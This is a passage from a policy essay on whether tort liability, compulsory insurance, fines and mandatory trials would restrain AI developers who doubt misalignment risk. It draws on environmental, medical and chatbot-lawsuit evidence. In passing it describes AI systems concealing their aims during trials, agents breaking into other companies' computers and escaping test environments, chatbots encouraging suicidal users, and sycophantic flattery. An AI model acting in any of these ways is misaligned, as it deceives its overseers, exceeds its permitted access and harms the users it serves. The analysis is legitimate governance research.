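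The scheme works only if enough rivals accept the best estimate of the risk. If three of the five accept it, they would save $90 million between them, which is enough to pay for the precaution. If only two accept it, they would save $60 million, which is too little. Shared liability can therefore restrain a lone sceptic, but it fails when sceptics are common in the industry.

The history of nuclear power also gives reason to doubt that sharing liability would make developers police one another. From 1975, American reactor owners had to share the cost of one another's accidents, but only after an accident happened. Trout points out that they did not create a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island in 1979. A developer can disregard a possible bill for another company's disaster as easily as one for its own. Collecting contributions in advance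 would help, though somebody would have to set the amounts.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each company is, using a formula based on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He hopes this would give companies a reason to become safer. As described, though, the formula mostly measures a company's size, so a big developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small careless one. Friedman recognises that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely find developers liable.

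Charging rivals for part of the damage might make developers more reckless. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money. He would allow exceptions for a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for example because a less scrupulous buyer could acquire its technology. The rivals' payments could then be loans to that company. The prospect of a rescue would matter little to a sceptical developer, who doesn't expect to cause a catastrophe.

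A developer that believes accidents happen only to careless competitors would be good at monitoring them, because it has a low *b* for its own systems and possibly a high one for everyone else's. Mensch, who blames his American rivals' negligence, would have a strong reason to inspect them if Mistral might have to pay for their accidents, though he would have to let them inspect Mistral in return.

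## Checking whether liability has changed what companies do

No researcher has yet measured how developers who dismiss misalignment respond to liability. The nearest evidence comes from older hazards, such as chemical spills and leaking fuel tanks, where economists have compared companies before and after a change in what an accident would cost them. These studies show how care responds to the amount a company would have to pay, but not how it responds to the belief factor. That factor was probably close to 1 for most of these companies, since fuel companies know that tanks leak.

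### Companies that can avoid the bill

American state laws on contaminated land come closest to testing strict liability against negligence. In 1987, 27 states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up sites outside the federal Superfund programme, and by 1995, 40 did. The other states held polluters liable only if they had been negligent. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe.

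The result depends heavily on the statistical method. States with worse spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison makes the rule look ineffective. In an earlier version of the study, Alberini and Austin (1999) used nine years of spill reports and found a benefit only after they modelled each state's choice of rule. Federal law also held polluters strictly liable for the worst sites throughout the period, so the study measures only the additional effect of the state laws.

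The published version links smaller firms to more releases in states with strict liability, perhaps because some companies had moved dangerous work to firms with few assets. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

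Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the whole economy. They studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure. A company can move such work to a small firm, which may have closed by the time anyone sues. Using data on new small firms from 1967 to 1980, they linked the tougher liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries. But companies contract out work for many reasons, and a count of new firms can't show why any particular company did so.

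A company that restructures to escape liability must expect to be sued. A developer with a *b* of 0.01 would save very little by moving a risky system into a subsidiary, unless it feared lawsuits that it considered unfounded. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies that take a risk seriously escape liability than about how companies that dismiss the risk ignore liability.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) draws a cleaner comparison from a 1998 Supreme Court ruling. Before the ruling, federal courts in some parts of the US could make a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to control it. Courts elsewhere generally required some abuse of the corporate form. The ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, rejected the broader tests, which reduced parents' exposure much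 more in the first group of places than in the second. Over the next five years, subsidiaries' plants in the first group increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to plants in the second.

Akey and Appel found that changes to equipment and processes that would have reduced pollution fell by 15% to 17%, while production and employment did not clearly change, so the plants do not seem to have polluted more because they were busier. Most of the extra pollution came from subsidiaries in weak financial health, and from parents that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. Plants report their own emissions. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground releases, so the estimate depends on the minority that do.

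These companies had good reason to believe they might have to pay for a cleanup. Of more than 900 publicly traded parents, 48% disclosed in 1997 that they were already cleaning up a site. If the response to liability shrank in proportion to *b*, as it does in the simplest version of the accident model, a 9% effect would fall to 0.09% at a *b* of 0.01. This is only an illustration, since *Bestfoods* removed only part of a parent's liability, but no plausible correction would make the sceptic's response large.

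Each extra layer of corporate hierarchy is associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence than the court case, because a company may put its dirtiest plants in the subsidiaries furthest down the hierarchy without increasing those plants' emissions.

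### Drillers and filling stations that had to insure

The studies of compulsory insurance are more useful for judging rules aimed at sceptics, because a premium can influence a buyer's precautions even if the buyer disagrees about the risk. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to obtain private cover for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

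*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared Texas producers before and after the change. Companies leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69%. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, which suggests that some of the improvement would have happened without the change.

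Part of the gain came from companies leaving the industry rather than improving their conduct. In the year the rule took effect, the share of producers leaving rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10%. The share reached 28% among the smallest fifth of producers, up from 16.5% the year before, but stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5%. Much of the production passed to larger companies with better environmental records, whose rate of violations hardly changed.

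This gives some support to letting insurers decide which companies may take a risk. Drillers who couldn't afford the cover had to leave, even if they thought their wells were perfectly safe. It is less clear that the same rule would improve the AI industry, because large Texas drillers had better records than small ones, whereas a large AI developer may be just as dismissive of misalignment as a small one. Frontier developers also resemble large drillers in an ordinary accident, which they can pay for, but small drillers in a catastrophe, which they can't.

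Another weakness of the blowout and violation figures is that they measure the change from June 2001, when the law passed, although no producer had to comply until the following March. Some companies may have prepared early, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the change to the insurance itself. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes from those two years and found them mostly procedural.

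The rule also did not solve the problem permanently. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, meaning wells with no known or solvent owner, up 37% in a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A campaigner in Texas blames the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found the same pattern in data on American wells in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged.

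The amount of cover may also be too low. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared the bonds that 13 states required with the average cost of plugging an orphaned well, and found the bonds too small in 11 of them. Regulators can set the required amount too low even when they know what plugging a well costs, and the worst harm an AI system could do is much harder to estimate.

Underground fuel tanks provide a better test of whether prices change conduct. In the late 1980s, federal rules required filling stations to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that covered this cost for a small fee. Such schemes typically charged $100 a tank each year, and an owner with an old steel tank paid the same as one with a new double-walled tank. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue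 its fund. Michigan closed its fund, so owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks.

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) found that the share of tanks that leaked then fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to neighbouring states. They estimated that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Owners had started closing or replacing their worst tanks before they leaked.

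The comparison isolates the effect of insurance type unusually well. Taxpayers bore most of the cost of the state funds, so careful and careless owners alike used one when they could. This means the safer owners had not simply chosen private insurance. All the states also faced the same federal deadline for protecting old tanks from corrosion. But the study compares insurance that rewards care with insurance that does not, so it can't show what would have happened if owners had carried no insurance.

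Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that insurance reduced toxic releases. They argue that fines after a leak fail because small firms go bankrupt rather than pay, and that safety rules fail because regulators can't inspect every firm. A regulator can check that a gas station has insurance more easily than it can check that the station maintains its tanks properly. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, since a regulator would have only a few developers to inspect.

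Neither tank study recorded what the owners believed about their tanks, but the Michigan result fits the prediction that a sceptic will take precautions to lower his premium. That prediction applies only where the insurer can observe what affects the risk. An insurer can ask how old a tank is and whether it has a second wall. The US has 12,000 new leaks a year, so insurers can also learn which tanks fail. They have no comparable information about AI systems that conceal their aims.

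### Doctors who expect to be sued

A developer who dismisses misalignment risk may still fear lawsuits, and the best evidence on how accurately people judge their risk of being sued comes from doctors. In 1992, Ann Lawthers and colleagues published a survey of New York doctors from a large Harvard study of medical injuries. The doctors estimated the risk of being sued at about three times the actual rate. Emily Carrier and colleagues used a 2008 national survey and found that fear of malpractice suits was widespread even in states where the measured risk was low.

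An error of that size could change a sceptical developer's decision. In the $20 million monitoring example, a developer with a *b* of 0.01 buys the monitoring under strict liability if it expects to avoid at least $19.25 million in legal trouble. If the true saving were $7 million and the developer overestimated it by as much as the New York doctors did, it would expect to save $21 million and so would buy the monitoring.

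But doctors overestimate their risk of malpractice claims, which are common. Anupam Jena and colleagues reported in 2011 that 7.4% of American doctors faced a claim in an average year, though only 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. Doctors therefore hear about colleagues' lawsuits throughout their careers. Nobody has heard about a colleague being sued over an AI catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI executives also overestimate that risk.

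Fear of lawsuits can also lead to the wrong precautions. In a 1996 study of elderly Americans with serious heart disease, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that laws directly reducing doctors' liability cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Some of the care given under the threat of liability had apparently protected doctors from lawsuits rather than protecting patients.

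### Asbestos and the cost of denial

Asbestos shows what can happen when an industry denies a hazard for decades and is held liable late. Asbestos fibres scar the lungs and cause cancers, often 20 to 40 years after a worker first breathes them in. British government inspectors documented the lung disease in 1930. By 1933 the leading American producer, Johns-Manville, had settled 11 lawsuits brought by workers, on condition that their lawyer bring no more.

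Those settlements did little to change the industry. Workers' compensation laws later restricted employees' suits against their own employers, and large-scale litigation began only when people who had installed the products sued the manufacturers. Claude Tomplait, a Texas insulation worker, sued in 1966 and lost. Clarence Borel, another insulation worker, sued in 1969 and won, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so, like Menlove with his haystack, a manufacturer could not avoid liability by failing to learn about the danger.

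Asbestos companies had begun to change their conduct before Borel won. Johns-Manville put warning labels on insulation in 1964, the year the physician Irving Selikoff presented evidence of widespread disease among insulation workers. Federal limits on workplace exposure followed in the early 1970s. American asbestos consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and had fallen to about 15,000 by 2000. Liability probably hastened the decline by making asbestos ruinously expensive to sell, but regulation and medical evidence also discouraged its use, and the dates alone aren't enough to separate these effects.

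Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 lawsuits pending. The trust that took over its liabilities soon ran short of money and cut payments to 10% of a claim's value in 1995, and later to about 5%. As the main producers went bankrupt, claimants turned to companies with weaker connections to asbestos. Researchers at RAND counted at least 8,400 defendants and 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002. They estimated that the litigation had cost $70 billion by then and that claimants had received about 42 cents of each dollar. Insurers, less-involved defendants and victims bore much of the cost of decisions that executives had made decades earlier.

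However, asbestos is an imperfect model of a developer with a low *b*, because many executives knew more than they admitted. In 1935 the president of another manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". A drafter can address such concealment by requiring disclosure, but that does less against an executive who has no hidden evidence because he never thought the danger worth investigating.

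### Chatbots after the deaths of users

Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users are the closest thing to a test of how liability affects AI companies themselves. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide at length with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their parents sued, and both companies changed their products.

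| Date | What had just happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI | Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline, a reminder after an hour of chatting and tighter limits on what minors could see |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opened an investigation | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls |
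| August and September 2025 | Raine's parents sued OpenAI, state attorneys general warned the company, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot makers | OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and introduced parental controls |
| October and November 2025 | California passed a law on companion chatbots, and US senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors | Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots |
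| January 2026 | Seven more suits against OpenAI, filed in November, were pending | OpenAI began estimating users' ages so that it could apply stricter settings to minors |

The lawsuits best explain the timing of the early changes. OpenAI described the weakness in its safeguards on the day Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI introduced its first measures at almost the same time as Garcia's complaint. But no court had yet ruled against either company, and each complaint made national news the day it was filed, so an executive worried only about reputation would have acted just as quickly.

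The largest change was Character.AI's decision to close open-ended chat to minors, and regulators probably contributed more to it than liability did. The decision came a year after Garcia sued and five months after a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. By then the company also faced scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission and a new California law, and its announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuit may have started the process by making the details of Setzer's conversations public, but the company had faced the threat of damages for a year without taking this step.

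Publicity alone can also change what a company does. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. No family had yet sued OpenAI over a death. The reversal suggests that a company will fix unwanted behaviour without a legal threat if customers can see the fault and the remedy is cheap.

Courts have decided little about who is liable. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided those claims. OpenAI denies causing Raine's death and has argued that he misused ChatGPT. Axios reported that by August 2026 the company faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a public nuisance. Calo expects courts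 to apply negligence law in such cases and thinks it can still push AI companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security.

### From frequent harms to a rare catastrophe

The chatbot cases are relevant to misalignment because neither company wanted its system to encourage a suicidal teenager. They show that developers will change a product after it behaves in ways they did not intend, but not that a developer will act on a danger it doesn't believe in. Once a complaint quotes the conversations, an executive can dispute that they caused a death but can hardly deny that the system produced them. His *b* for another such conversation is then no longer close to zero, whatever he thinks of an AI takeover.

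A sceptical developer will learn from experience that it has underestimated a risk only if accidents are frequent. Suppose a developer thinks an accident is a hundred times less likely than the best estimate, and the best estimate is right. If that estimate is 20% a year, the developer has an 89% chance of having at least one accident within ten years and learning that it was wrong. If the estimate is 0.2% a year, the chance is only 2%. A developer that badly underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe will therefore probably go a decade without an accident that reveals its mistake.

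Ten years without a disaster would also be weak evidence that the sceptic is right. That outcome is almost as likely if the annual risk is 0.2% as if it is 0.002%, so it should reduce the odds in favour of the higher figure by only about 2%. People rarely reason so carefully, and a developer that has released many systems without a disaster will probably become more confident that the risk is low than the evidence justifies.

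A helpline notice or an age check also costs far less than a long delay to a release. Journalists can show the public how chatbots cause harm by publishing conversations, but they would have no such conversation to publish if a system concealed its aims. Even a large response to the chatbot suits would therefore be weak evidence that liability could delay a dangerous release.

Lawsuits over agents that break into other companies' computers would be more informative, since sceptics and believers agree that such incidents happen but disagree about what they mean. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. If they sue, researchers could compare how other developers respond. If developers everywhere improved their sandboxes, that would be consistent with LeCun's view that the problem is poor containment.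 If companies whose leaders still dismiss misalignment waited longer before release, that would be the first good evidence that liability can change the decisions most affected by disbelief.

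## Deciding what to leave to direct rules

Lawmakers can order developers to run a test or install a safeguard before any accident happens, rather than wait for lawsuits over escaped agents. A developer can comply even if it thinks the safeguard is pointless. The hard part is deciding which precautions to order and which to leave to liability.

### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a journal in 1984), Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

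When the party creating a risk knows more about it than a regulator does, that is normally a reason to prefer liability to direct rules. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his backyard, who knows better than any official whether it might hit his neighbour's garage. An AI developer likewise knows its own system best, but it can still misjudge the danger. Liability leaves the developer both to gather the facts and to judge the risk, whereas a rule can require it to run tests and hand over the results for someone else to judge.

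Shavell extended his model to injurers who misjudge a risk that the regulator understands. In his numerical example, each injurer has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued for any harm it does. If the injurers estimate the harm correctly, the best rule requires each to spend at least $70 on care, and liability leads most to spend more. The best minimum rises to $81 if an accident would do $10,000 more harm than they think, and no rule is needed if it would do $10,000 less. The more an industry underestimates a risk, the stricter the rules should be, provided the regulator's estimate is right.

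A developer's ability to pay matters less if it is a sceptic, because it would ignore the threat of even a judgment it could afford. But Ramakrishnan warns that after an accident, a developer awaiting a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may race to build something more powerful in the hope of earning enough to survive. Larger damages would make this danger worse. A regulator with the power to stop a release can restrain even a developer that is nearly bankrupt.

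Injurers may escape suit because victims can't trace the harm, as when nobody knows whether a man's lung cancer came from his workplace. In Shavell's model, an injurer with assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*,

where *h* is the harm and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the injurer's assets. A sceptic multiplies the second term by *b* as well, so disbelief has the same effect as a low chance of being sued. A developer with a *b* of 0.01 that is certain to face a lawsuit takes only as much care as a believer with a 1% chance of facing one. In Shavell's example, a uniform rule already does better than liability when injurers have $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued. He also found that if the incentive is weak enough, adding liability to the rule produces no further care.

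Liability has the advantage of lower administrative costs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains that inspectors normally check compliance whether or not anyone gets hurt, whereas courts examine a defendant's care only after harm. The saving is large when there are millions of injurers, as with drivers, but smaller for frontier models, which only a few companies train. If inspecting one developer cost $2 million, that would be small compared with the $55 million net benefit of the monitoring in the earlier example.

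### Penalties before any harm

Lawmakers could penalise a developer for skipping a required test, hiding its results or releasing a system without permission, even if no harm results, just as police can fine a drunk driver who has hit nobody.

Suppose a rule requires the $20 million monitoring, and inspectors have an 80% chance of noticing if it is missing. A fine above $25 million makes complying cheaper than skipping the monitoring. This calculation doesn't depend on the developer's *b*, so the fine works even on a developer who puts the risk at zero. Under liability, damages would have to be about $133 billion to persuade a developer with a *b* of 0.01.

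Inspections deter a developer only if it expects to be caught. A developer that doubts this will soon learn it is wrong, because its chance of escaping detection in two yearly inspections is only 4%. If it doubts that a rare catastrophe will happen, it could go decades without finding out whether it is wrong.

Fines are less suitable for decisions about release. If a delay would cost the developer $1 billion, the developer saves money by releasing and paying any smaller fine, and legislators may be reluctant to authorise a larger one. An order forbidding the release avoids this problem.

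A rule also can't make a sceptic try hard. A developer that considers a test pointless may run it on an easy version of the task, or assign its least experienced staff. Ramakrishnan wants independent experts to have legal power to check the work. He warns that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the outside testing organisations and may still own shares in the companies they test. The organisations also depend on those companies for access to their models. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, and a ban on holding such shares would reduce the conflict of interest.

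### Making executives pay

Two of the penalties Ramakrishnan proposes are for not hiring independent investigators and for omitting a precaution that a comparable rival takes. After a catastrophe, he would also apply both to the company's directors and officers personally. They would then have to pay from personal wealth that the law normally protects when a company fails.

The effect of personal liability on a sceptic depends partly on who pays for the precaution. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the company and, on the best estimate, has a 0.2% chance of losing a $1 billion fortune to liability for a disaster. The expected loss is $2 million. Independent audits would remove that risk and cost the company $5 million, of which the founder's share is $500,000. A founder who believed the estimate would buy the audits. A founder with a *b* of 0.01, who puts the risk at a hundredth of the estimate,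 would expect to lose only $20,000 and would decline. A director who owns no shares pays nothing for the audits, so even a slight worry is reason enough to vote for them. Personal liability may therefore work better on the board than on the founder, unless the company's insurance covers the directors.

Lawmakers could avoid relying on anyone's fear of catastrophe by penalising executives for false statements. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An executive who thinks misalignment is science fiction can honestly certify that his system is safe, so an AI certificate should cover facts that don't depend on his opinion, such as which tests the company ran and what they found.

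### Rules first or liability first

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, filling the gap until regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Victims may not be able to trace their losses to an AI system. For example, if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Tort law also does little about harms such as election interference, and lawsuits can take years or decades.

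They argue that under liability, the companies that push ahead fastest will be those that judge their models safest, "however irrationally". They therefore want rules that require every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

Weil replied that liability should be the central policy and that others should fill its gaps. Regulators understand frontier systems less well than the companies building them do, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and no set of rules short of a global ban would ensure it. Rules can spread established practices, whereas strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better ones. He accepts that some rules would clearly be worth their cost, but thinks developers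 who expected to pay for harm would very likely do what those rules require anyway.

That last claim fails for a sceptic. A developer with a *b* of 0.01 won't buy even the $20 million monitoring under either standard of liability, so making a sceptic buy it takes the direct rules that Weil considers nearly redundant.

Weil's argument about regulators' ignorance still holds, but it doesn't show that liability would work better on a developer who dismisses the risk, since that developer has little reason to search for precautions that regulators have missed. His answer is compulsory insurance, which he calls a "hybrid" of liability and regulation, but insurers need much the same knowledge as regulators to reward particular safeguards.

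Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore have the better argument about established precautions. Liability remains useful for precautions nobody has discovered, because it motivates developers who take the risk seriously to look for them. Chen et al. reach a partly similar result in a model of AI products. In their model, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy, but rules limiting the risk of extreme harm can do better than liability when research could reduce that risk.

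The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Weil accepts that direct rules may be necessary for openly released models. If Chinese companies learned from a model that Meta had released, and OpenAI hurried in response and caused an accident, no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. He also thinks rules may be needed to protect models from theft by foreign governments.

Ramakrishnan's own view has shifted toward liability and then away from it. Four months after the joint article, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that lawmakers should build on tort law. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that relying mainly on liability was becoming untenable.

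### A limited trial before full release

Weil's objection is weaker against a rule that makes developers find out how dangerous a system is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models such a rule. In the model, a developer chooses how novel its system will be, and greater novelty makes the harm to others more uncertain. The developer can release the system to everybody at once or try it on a few users first. Its liability in each period cannot exceed its revenue.

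Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million, which is also its full value to users. It has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm and otherwise does none. The expected harm is $200 million, twice the system's value, so nobody should release it untested. But the developer can lose only its revenue, so it expects to pay $10 million in damages and releases the system. If the law required a test first, the developer would release the system only if it proved harmless, because damages from a harmful system would take all the revenue and leave it nothing to gain.

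In this version of the model, both the trial and liability are necessary. Liability alone may not persuade the developer to run the trial. A trial followed by official approval, without liability, blocks the worst releases but leaves the developer free to design systems that are too risky, because other people bear most of the harm. The trial and liability together come close to the ideal result without official approval.

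That result assumes that everyone shares the same beliefs and that the trial reveals the harm completely. In the latest version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop both assumptions. Developers are more optimistic than society, some expect no harm, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Even unlimited liability then fails. A tax charged in advance could work if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs, but it would have to be higher for optimists, so optimists would pretend to be worried.

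The trial also leaves some doubt about the harm. Suppose it lowers the chance only from 10% to 6%. The expected harm is then $120 million, still more than the system is worth, but because liability is capped, the developer expects to pay $6 million and releases the system. After a trial, capped liability is no longer enough to prevent the release, even if the developer accepts the estimate.

In the 2026 version's solution, the regulator limits the number of users in the trial and then uses the results to approve or forbid a full release. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs to do this.

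| Assumptions | Capped liability alone | Compulsory trial, then capped liability | Compulsory trial, then official approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs, and the trial reveals all the harm (2023) | Developer may skip the trial | Close to ideal | Developer designs systems that are too risky |
| Shared beliefs, and the trial leaves some doubt (2026) | Developer may skip the trial | Developer may still release a harmful system | Ideal |
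| Developer more optimistic than society (2026) | Developer may skip the trial | Developer may still release a harmful system | Ideal |

The last column improves partly because the 2026 model starts with a finished system. That model therefore does not address the earlier finding that approval alone leads to designs that are too risky.

Some limited trials already take place. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. But Anthropic takes misalignment seriously, and a compulsory trial would matter most for developers who would not choose one. More than 50 financial regulators let companies try new products on a limited number of customers. The EU's AI Act also provides for supervised trials, while the US has relied more on liability.

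The method works only if the trial is informative and the release is reversible. A system that conceals its aims could behave perfectly for a thousand users, which would make the regulator more confident in approving it. A developer also can't recall a system once its weights are public. In the model, the regulator forbids an irreversible release if the system's expected harm exceeds its benefits, so somebody must again estimate the harm without a full trial.

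### Sceptical regulators and outdated rules

Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so their policy is only as good as those beliefs. A regulator who thinks the risk is a fifth as large as the best estimate would value the monitoring at $15 million, and so would not require a developer to spend $20 million on it. Direct rules replace the developer's judgement with an official's, but the official may have the same doubts about the risk, possibly picked up from the industry.

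Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder for companies to influence because many judges and juries in different states decide the cases. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside regulation. Legislators can also write the most important tests into the statute so that a sceptical agency cannot quietly drop them.

Rules may also fall behind the technology, which is most harmful with sceptics, because they will probably do the minimum until the rule changes. A developer who fears liability may adopt a better safeguard before any rule requires it. Courts can consider each accident on its facts, but they are slow, and most claims settle before a judgment that could guide other companies.

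A statute will last longer if it names the dangers developers must investigate, such as deception or escape from a test environment, and lets an agency update the methods for investigating them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that lawmakers should both write rules and build institutions that produce them. Her examples include registers of frontier models and autonomous agents, and regulatory markets, in which companies buy supervision from private regulators licensed by the government. These regulators might adapt faster than an agency, but a sceptical developer would look for the most lenient one, just as it would look for the most lenient insurer.

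### Whether compliance should excuse a developer

By default, following a safety rule is evidence that a developer took care, but a court can still find the developer negligent. Under strict liability, compliance doesn't affect whether the developer must pay. In Shavell's model, a regulator can't tailor a rule to every company, so it should set a modest minimum and let liability push riskier companies to take more care. Lawmakers might therefore want to keep these defaults. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, similarly recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for harms that don't lead to lawsuits.

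Suppose the law requires the $20 million monitoring, and a better version costs another $10 million and lowers the chance of the $5 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.1%. The improvement prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a strictly liable developer who accepts the estimate buys it. If complying with the law excused the developer from liability, buying the improvement would save it nothing. A sceptic with a *b* below 0.5 doesn't buy the better version either way, so this defence would weaken safety at the companies that take the risk most seriously.

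The argument for a defence is that it would be fair to developers who did everything the law asked and would give certainty to those planning a release. Van der Merwe and colleagues recognise this but worry that tying protection to existing standards would stop safety practices from improving while those practices are still at an early stage. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers who opt into certification from liability for their customers' misuse. Such protection can attract sceptical developers to a voluntary scheme, but lawmakers need not offer it in return for obeying a compulsory rule.

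A full defence would be most dangerous if the regulator also underestimated misalignment risk. The rule would then be too weak, and the defence would block the lawsuits that might expose the mistake.

A narrower defence is easier to justify. Compliance could protect a developer from punitive damages, or from a negligence claim about a specific danger that the regulator examined before approving the release. The developer should lose that protection if it withheld relevant test results, even if it thought they were unimportant.

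## Testing current bills against a developer who does not believe

Legislators have to make many choices in a single liability bill, including whether compliance should excuse a developer. Seven questions help show whether such a bill would affect a developer who dismisses misalignment risk.

1. What must the claimant prove: carelessness, a defect, or only that the system caused the harm?
2. Which companies are liable, and can a parent company, a foreign developer or a publisher of open weights escape?
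3. How much harm must happen before the law applies?
4. Who pays if the developer cannot?
5. Must the developer buy insurance, how much, and from whom?
6. Can courts award punitive damages after a near miss, even if the developer sincerely saw no danger?
7. Whose estimate of the risk decides what the developer does before an accident?

The last question matters most for a sceptical developer. If the answer is the developer's own estimate, good answers to the other six will change little.

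### Liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration presents liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On October 9 his AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it named no penalty.

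Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough to hold AI developers liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law hasn't settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc reported that Weil fears an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible. Congress could fill these gaps with a statute, so they undermine the case for relying on existing law but not the case for liability.

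Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on September 30 to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he also said that courts can adapt state tort law to AI, and that the Federal Trade Commission can use its powers against unfair and deceptive practices. Most Republicans on the panel were more worried about competition. Rick Scott said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America has to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China.

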